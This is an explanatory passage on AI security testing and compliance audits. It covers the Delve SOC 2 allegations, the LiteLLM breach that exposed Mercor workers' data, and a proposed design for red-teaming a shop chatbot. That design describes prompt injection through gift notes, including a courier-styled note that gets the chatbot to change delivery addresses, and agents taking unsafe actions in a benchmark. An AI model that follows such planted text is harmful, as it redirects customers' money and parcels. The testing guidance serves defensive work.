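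The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

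The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Emissions are also easier to recheck than a chatbot's resistance to attack. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but if a second tester breaks the chatbot, the first can reply, perhaps correctly, that the attack was outside the scope of the test. An AI tester who wants to please the client can therefore do so more easily without reporting anything false.

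Accountants issue the SOC 2 reports that many software companies show their customers. Unlike most AI testers, they have formal rules on independence, but it is less clear whether anyone enforces those rules well. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the American accountants' institute (AICPA), state boards and the securities regulator each supervise part of the system, but that it's unclear who checks the reports private companies use to win contracts. A dispute in 2026 made that question urgent.

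### What a whistleblower alleged about Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software to help companies get SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. Inc. explains that whether a small company wins a contract with a large one can depend on these documents. Delve promised to get them in days instead of weeks or months, and it claims more than 1,700 customers.

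In March 2026 a client of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, alleged that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, and that cooperative audit firms then signed them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this.

DeepDelver's account of being a client follows the same steps as the shop's story, except that some of the statements were false. Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The client could publish a "trust page", a public list of its security measures, before doing any work. The page listed data-recovery exercises that the company had never held, and a penetration test when it had only ever had an automated scan.

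When a prospective customer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's software answered about 70 percent of the questions, in some cases claiming that the 200-hour test had been done. DeepDelver's company knew these answers were wrong and sent them anyway: "We kept our mouths shut." Quite a few large buyers never looked at the report or the trust page. Others asked to see the penetration test, which didn't exist, and the company lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

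DeepDelver's other evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to clients' draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices. In 259 of them, the auditor was supposed to have tested the client's controls over several months. All 259 recorded that the auditor couldn't test how the client announced important staff changes, because there hadn't been any. Even if nine in ten companies went three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did would be less than one in 100 billion. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in the description of its own company.

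Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that Delve can't issue fake reports because independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It also argues that reports naturally resemble each other because clients adopt a fixed set of controls from the same standards. That would explain identical lists of controls much better than identical test results. The leaked files were drafts, though, and the versions that auditors signed may have been different. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the drafts unchanged.

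Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a later statement. *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered its clients free re-audits and penetration tests, dropped some audit firms, and halted any automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" by somebody who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its internal data. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the files are genuine, and Delve had already confirmed that the spreadsheet was its own.

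MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. In late May, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) still referred to the claims against Delve as allegations.

The accountants' institute has since tightened its checks on firms that issue SOC 2 reports, without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and testing procedures fail to meet professional standards. Reviewers who suspect this may compare about five of a firm's engagements. A retailer could similarly ask an AI testing firm for redacted reports on two different products. If the attacks and the wording are the same in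 both, the firm probably never adapted its tests to either product.

### The workers at the end of the chain

One of Delve's clients was the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source program that developers use to connect their software to models from many AI companies. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's page for business customers described the company as certified for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the certifications.

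Attackers stole the credentials that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. According to a timeline by the software company TierZero, they published two malicious versions on 24 March 2026, and these stayed available for about three hours. The trade blog ComplianceHub.Wiki dates the attack three days later and gives its duration as 40 minutes. It reports that the malicious code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. On 30 March LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was changing its compliance provider. It would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents through Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement didn't mention Delve.

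Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed that it was one of thousands of victims. A criminal group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of the company's data, including passports and recorded interviews. Mercor's contract workers began to sue on 1 April, and by 23 April there were at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

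One of the suits also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated the evidence for LiteLLM's certificates, and that LiteLLM then displayed the certificates to users such as Mercor. These claims were unproven when ComplianceHub.Wiki described them in April. Mercor wasn't a Delve client.

Whatever the courts decide, the workers will probably recover little from Mercor, which investors had valued at $10 billion. A survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 found that people typically received between $1 and $5 each. At that rate, the 40,000 or so people in one of the proposed classes would receive at most $200,000 in total, though the sensitivity of the data could push the amount higher.

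Critics of compliance theater could easily read too much into this case. LiteLLM's certificates covered general security, not how a model responds to hostile text. No one has shown that LiteLLM's controls were poor, or that a scrupulous audit would have kept the publishing credentials safe. Even a scrupulous auditor reports only on the controls a company had during some past period, and doesn't promise that attackers will fail.

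The case is better evidence that a security claim can affect people far removed from it. Mercor's workers hadn't chosen LiteLLM, and most had probably never heard of it. They couldn't have questioned its certificates, but their passports were in the stolen data.

### Compliance and break-ins in ordinary security

If the allegations are true, Delve's clients weren't really compliant, but even organisations that follow a standard perfectly can have serious security problems. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three American standards, which protect tax records, card payments and the electric grid. They found 148 problems, of varying severity, that could still arise in organisations that followed these standards literally, as checklists. Experts at organisations that use the standards then assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed that 36 existed in their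 own systems and thought that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

The researchers also found no clear way to report a flaw in a standard to the people responsible for it. OWASP does better because it takes public suggestions and has revised its list in response.

The study didn't examine organisations that follow no standard, which may well have more problems. For that comparison, defenders of minimum standards can point to Cyber Essentials, whose requirements include firewalls and prompt software updates. The British government says organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims.

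Much of that gap could come from who chooses to certify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful firms make a claim once in 200 years and careless firms once in 20. If only careful firms get the certificate, and nine in ten uncertified firms are careless, certified firms will average 89 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones even if certification has no effect.

Selection that strong is unlikely, so the scheme probably does some good. Careless firms sometimes certify because a customer insists. Selection can also make the scheme look less effective than it is, since firms that need a certificate to win government contracts may attract more attackers than a local bakery. Researchers could get a better estimate by following the same firms before and after they certify, or by offering free certification to some firms at random.

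There is also good reason to expect basic controls to work, because many attacks on ordinary computers exploit known flaws that already have fixes. Installing updates stops these attacks however clever the attacker is. The shop's fixed checks are similar, but prompt injection has no complete fix. Even at face value, the Cyber Essentials figure therefore gives some support to the middle column of the shop's list of checks and very little to a pass on injection.

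### Why failures after a passed test stay hidden

There is no well-known public case of an AI product passing an assessment of its model's behaviour and then falling to an attack that the assessment was supposed to cover. Such a case would be the obvious way to show that AI testing gives false assurance. LiteLLM comes closest, but its certificates did not cover model behaviour.

Such cases would be hard to spot even if they were common. Companies usually keep their test reports private, so an outsider who hears that a chatbot leaked addresses can't know that it had passed a test for that. The shop may not make the connection either. It sees that a parcel went to the wrong place, and unless somebody saves and reads the gift note, it will blame the customer or the courier. Even if the shop works out what happened, neither it nor the testing firm has any reason to publish the story, and both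 may worry about being sued.

The most open testing also produces few failures of this kind, because it doesn't result in a pass. When Anthropic publishes the rate at which attackers beat one of its models, a later successful attack doesn't contradict what the company claimed.

The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that passes are reliable, but without such cases critics can't show that hollow passes have led to many break-ins. Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence, since a court can order companies to hand over reports they would never publish. The suit against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker could produce such evidence about general security certificates, if it reaches that stage.

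### Would better wording be enough?

Testers and guide writers can reply that none of this is their fault. OWASP doesn't offer its lists as certificates. If a firm sets out what it tried and what it didn't, and the shop's web team then writes "tested" with no details, the web team is to blame, and so is the retailer for not asking. Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues that buyers can't treat checking a supplier's SOC 2 report as a box-ticking exercise. Careful checking is also in buyers' own interest. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable.

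The reply is fair but incomplete. Checklists aren't the main cause of the misunderstanding, since a bare claim to have "red-teamed" a model can mislead people in the same way. But a famous list makes it easier to overstate what was tested, because "OWASP Top 10" sounds like an approval to people who don't know what OWASP is. A testing firm also often knows why its client wants the report. If the client has asked for the cheapest test that will satisfy a questionnaire, the firm can predict that its careful list of limits will be dropped or ignored.

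If the wording misleads clients, clearer wording might fix the problem. The shop's sales page could say, "In March, an outside firm tried one attack for each of ten common risks, and none worked." A careful buyer would learn a lot from that and would know to ask for more.

The law gives sellers some reason to be accurate. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of adults and children without their consent. The allegations are unproven, and they concern claims that the states say were false. A true claim such as "tested against the OWASP Top 10" would be harder to attack, although Virginia's case also relies on concealment, which is closer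 to leaving out the limits of a test.

Accountants have already tried precise wording, and it hasn't been enough. Their institute insists that a SOC 2 report isn't a certification, and an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast set out to explain why, but LiteLLM's page for business customers called the company "certified" anyway. Sellers benefit from the shorter, stronger word, and a seller who gives it up alone loses business. If one seller discloses that its testing consisted of ten single attempts while a competitor writes "independently tested and secure", a hurried buyer will pick the competitor.

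The buyer's form can also undo good wording. A yes/no box has no room for the number of attempts, so even a scrupulous firm would have to tick yes. Good wording can't help against a seller who makes up the test, or protect people like Mercor's workers, who never see a claim.

In DeepDelver's account, the trust page and the questionnaire answers satisfied buyers who took them at face value, but not those who asked to see the penetration test. The retailer could ask the shop for the full report and have the testing firm send it directly, so that nobody at the shop can remove anything from it. It could also choose the tester itself and write the fee into the contract, which would remove the shop's influence over the result.

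That works for a retailer with security staff and enough bargaining power to insist. A small company that buys the same chatbot software has neither, and its customers have even less influence over the supplier. Both depend on larger buyers having asked first and on the supplier having fixed the product for everyone.

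## Test designs that combine a fixed core with open-ended attack

A retailer that commissions its own test of the shop's chatbot still has to specify what it wants tested. If it asks only for the OWASP list, it may again get a single attempt at each of the ten items. If it instead asks a talented hacker to break in by any means, it may get one impressive break-in without learning whether anyone checked the refund program. Few people on either side would recommend these extremes, and one contract can include the tests they do recommend.

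Such a test has a fixed core that checks for known weaknesses every time, with the same rule for success. Where the result depends on the model, the tester repeats the attempts and reports the success rate. The contract reserves some days for attacks that the tester designs for this product, and the client pays for those days even if the attacks find nothing. The client reruns the core after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

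The fixed core gives defenders of checklists a minimum standard for weak testers and results they can compare. The days reserved for open-ended attack address the critics' complaint about the tester who noticed something odd in a gift note but moved on because the contract promised a result for every checklist item.

### Questions to settle before, during and after

Feffer and colleagues, who found most public red-teaming exercises too vague, drew up a bank of questions for deciding what goes into each part. The table condenses the questions and adds answers the shop might give.

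| Phase | What the bank asks | The shop's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version will the team test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Why this weakness and not another, and how much risk is acceptable? What counts as success, and could someone reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? | The live version with its filters on. A thief who wants refunds or parcels. Success means that money, a parcel or private data goes to the wrong person. One outside tester, who knows little about the shop's customers. |
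| During | How much time and computing do the testers have, and does that match a real adversary? What instructions, access, methods and automated tools do they get? | Ten days. The chat window, gift notes and the programs behind the chatbot's tools. Software to send attacks in bulk. |
| After | Who sees the report, and why withhold any details? What did the exercise cost in time, computing, money and expertise? Did it meet the criteria set beforehand? Who will repair the faults, and how will anyone know that the repairs work? | The retailer gets the full report, but the shop doesn't publish the notes that worked. A named developer repairs each fault, and the tester checks the repair. |

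The question bank is a checklist in that somebody can go down it filling in answers. But its questions are about what people decided and why, and it doesn't list attacks to run. A new kind of jailbreak therefore doesn't make it out of date, and a tester who has answered every question still has to carry out attacks.

The answers also tend to show when a test was thin. The firm that made ten single attempts would have to say how long it spent and whether its resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary", and couldn't just answer "pass".

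A firm could still write one set of plausible answers and paste it into every report. Feffer and colleagues left evaluating the question bank to future research, so there is no evidence yet that testers who use it find more problems. Because the bank sets no minimum amount of testing, a firm could also answer every question honestly without sending a single request to the refund program.

### Coverage agreed in advance

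OWASP advises testers to set the minimum coverage before the attack, because a tester who defines it afterward will be tempted to define it as whatever they happened to do. For products that act through tools, it names four layers to cover: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. For products that search documents, the tester should also state which sources and access boundaries the test will include.

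Text reaches the shop's model through the chat window, gift notes, help pages and order records. If the tester has time to attack only the chat window and gift notes, the table of findings should list the other two as untested, alongside the faults, so that a manager who reads only the table will see them.

Tests can also appear to cover more than they did. OWASP tells testers to submit their text through the product's real input route and confirm that it reaches the model before judging how the model reacts. If the shop's software cuts gift notes off after 40 characters, 300 refusals may mean only that the model never saw the attacks. Testers should also check that each safeguard works in ordinary use before attacking it, or they can't tell whether it failed under attack or never worked.

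A chatbot that refuses every request would pass nearly every attack test in the core, even though it would be useless. OWASP therefore recommends sending ordinary requests as well, which for the shop would include a valid refund request on day 29.

### Planning for a fooled model

Invicti quotes the goal in OWASP's 2026 list, which is to build the system around the model so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". A tester can check whether a product meets that goal.

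In practice this means limiting what the model may do and where its output may go. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP traces excessive agency to functions the product doesn't need, permissions wider than the job requires, and too much freedom to act alone. A shop chatbot that can change the delivery address on any order without confirmation has all three problems. The shop could remove the function, restrict it to the logged-in customer's orders, or make the customer confirm each change.

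The hostile gift note would get past the second of these measures. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that while a model is processing somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A chatbot reading a gift note would then have only the privileges of the note's writer and couldn't access the recipient's account, however persuasive the note was. The shop would be less convenient to use, since a recipient who had just asked about the parcel might have to change the address on the website.

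David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a good use for an LLM. Testers should be able to reach that conclusion and recommend that the chatbot stop issuing refunds.

### The tester stands in for the fooled model

According to David C, the worst that prompt injection can do through a product's tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. So instead of searching for a note that makes the chatbot request a fraudulent refund, the tester can send that request directly to the refund tool.

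*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) takes this approach to the software frameworks on which developers build agents. It treats the model as untrusted, assumes that an injection has already worked, and tests whether the framework carries out the resulting request, such as a refund to the attacker's account. The title refers to the common confusion of access to a tool with authorization for each use of it. A program may be right to let a chatbot use the refund tool, but it still has to check whether a particular refund should go to a particular account.

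The tester now asks what a tricked model can do, which is much easier to answer reliably than whether an attacker can trick it. A hostile gift note can be worded in endless ways, but the shop's chatbot might have only four tools. If the tester thinks of six harmful requests for each tool, such as a refund larger than the price or a lookup of a stranger's order, that makes 24 requests. One try at each is usually enough, as with the shop's other fixed checks.

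The list of harmful requests has to be good, though. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested indirect prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks. The table shows how often the agent took an unsafe action under four arrangements, for two of the risks.

| Risk | No protection | Safety instructions only | Most dangerous tool blocked | Rules applied to each proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
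| Unsafe change to access rules | 83% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 100% | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Blocking the most dangerous tool stopped the unsafe changes but did nothing to protect sensitive information, because the agent could still look up the network's layout. A tester who tried only unsafe changes would have found no failures. The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but the sensitive-information row appears to rest on only a dozen cases, and rules can stop only the actions their writers thought to describe.

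Some harms never pass through a tool. If the chatbot invents a warranty or reveals private data it has already received, a refund program can't block it. Confirmation steps also depend on people, and OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency or a long run of approval requests gets them to click yes. Testers therefore still need to try repeatedly to trick the model, but they can concentrate on the harms that nothing else would stop.

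### Ten days with the shop's chatbot

The division of time below is an example. A product with more tools would need more time for the direct requests, and one that mostly answers questions would need less.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the "before" questions, set the minimum coverage, and check that ordinary refunds and address changes work |
| 2–3 | Send harmful requests straight to the refund, order and search programs, and do the other fixed checks |
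| 4–5 | Send known attacks in many wordings, repeat the promising ones, and read the flagged replies |
| 6–8 | Attack this chatbot in whatever way looks most promising |
| 9 | Write the report and give the shop the faults to repair |
| 10 | After the repairs, test them |

Suppose that on day 2 the refund program pays out on a forty-day-old order, because the thirty-day rule exists only in the chatbot's instructions. The fault was already there when the shop passed its ten checks, but it went unnoticed because the chatbot refused a late refund and nobody tested the refund program directly.

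On days 4 and 5, software sends 300 differently worded gift notes, and two of them get the chatbot to change the delivery address. Under the old contract, the tester would have recorded a success rate below 1 percent and moved on to the next item. Under this design, the tester has three days to find out why those two worked. Both resembled messages from a courier, and by day 8 the tester has a courier note that works about one time in five.

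OWASP advises testers looking for altered inputs that make a model misclassify something to keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. The same rule suits this part of the shop's test. Three days is probably longer than most thieves would spend trying to steal a toaster, but a bank's tester should expect far more patient attackers.

The test also shows whether anyone at the shop notices an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool requests can be an early warning. If 300 strange gift notes and a day of rejected refund requests set off no alarm, the tester should report that as well. OWASP lets testers count a fast response in the product's favour when they decide whether a successful attack is an acceptable risk.

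The shop then moves the date check into the refund program and makes the order system wait for the recipient to confirm any new address. On day 10 the tester sends the courier note 50 more times. The chatbot obeys it 11 times, because the repair did not make the model harder to fool, but the order system redirects no parcels.

The testing needed after a change depends on what changed. A new model or new instructions can change how the chatbot reacts to every note, so the shop should rerun the 300 notes, the courier note and the ordinary requests. Its developers can run the software overnight and read the flagged replies in the morning. The shop needs to rerun the 24 direct requests only when someone changes the programs that answer them. A new tool needs its own list of harmful requests and more time for open-ended attack, because it gives attackers new goals.

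### Replacing "no critical findings"

The first page of the shop's old report could have described almost any test. The new one could read:

> From 7 to 18 September 2026, one tester attacked version 4.2 of the chatbot through the chat window, gift notes and direct requests to its tools, but not through help pages or order records. After repairs, the most successful gift note fooled the chatbot in 11 of 50 tries (95 percent upper bound of 34 percent), but no parcel moved without the recipient's confirmation. The refund, order and search programs rejected all 24 harmful requests. This result expires on 18 December 2026, or earlier if the shop changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

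The upper bound applies only to that one note, as explained in the discussion of repeated tries, and a cleverer thief may write a more effective one. The sentence about the parcel will probably stay true longer, because it depends on the order system. Three months is an arbitrary lifetime, though it matches the quarterly refresh that Gray Swan plans for its contest benchmark.

Someone will probably still want to shorten this for a slide. "A gift note can fool the chatbot but can't move a parcel unless the customer confirms; expires 18 December" would fit on one line, and a procurement officer would be unlikely to mistake it for a certificate.

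### What the combined test costs

In 2025 Forrester told buyers to expect prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Even $25,000 might be more than a thief could steal from a small shop. The shop's developers know its refund program better than an outsider would, so they could save money by running the fixed checks themselves and hiring an expert only for the days of open-ended attack.

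Those experts may be hard to find. OWASP says that a team needs both AI and attack expertise, plus someone who understands search engineering if the product searches documents. One cheaper possibility is to give a larger group of non-experts open instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues think this could widen the range of risks explored, though none of the exercises they studied had used this approach. Experts would still have to judge the results.

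Findings from the open-ended days are also hard to compare because they depend so heavily on the tester. The report should therefore list them separately from the core results and never combine the two into one score. It should also say how many hours the tester spent, so that a retailer whose tester finds nothing at least knows whether the search took an afternoon or a week. Feffer and colleagues found that none of the six exercises had published its full cost, although they thought this information relatively safe to release.

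The new requirements can also become boxes to tick, and this has already begun. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells penetration tests, offers a nine-item checklist that opens with "Assume prompt injection will succeed". The advice is good, and the item also asks for a map of every place where untrusted text can reach the model, but a busy manager could tick it just by agreeing with it. A firm could likewise run a stock collection of jailbreaks for three days and call that open-ended attack.

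Some checklist items are harder to mark as done without running the test. For example, if an item reads "The refund program refused a forty-day-old order," the retailer can ask to see the request and the reply. For the open-ended days, the retailer could ask for the tester's notes on the attacks that failed, including why the tester tried them and what the tester thought to try next after seeing the replies. Software can now write convincing notes, so the retailer should also pick a few attempts and check them against the chatbot's logs.
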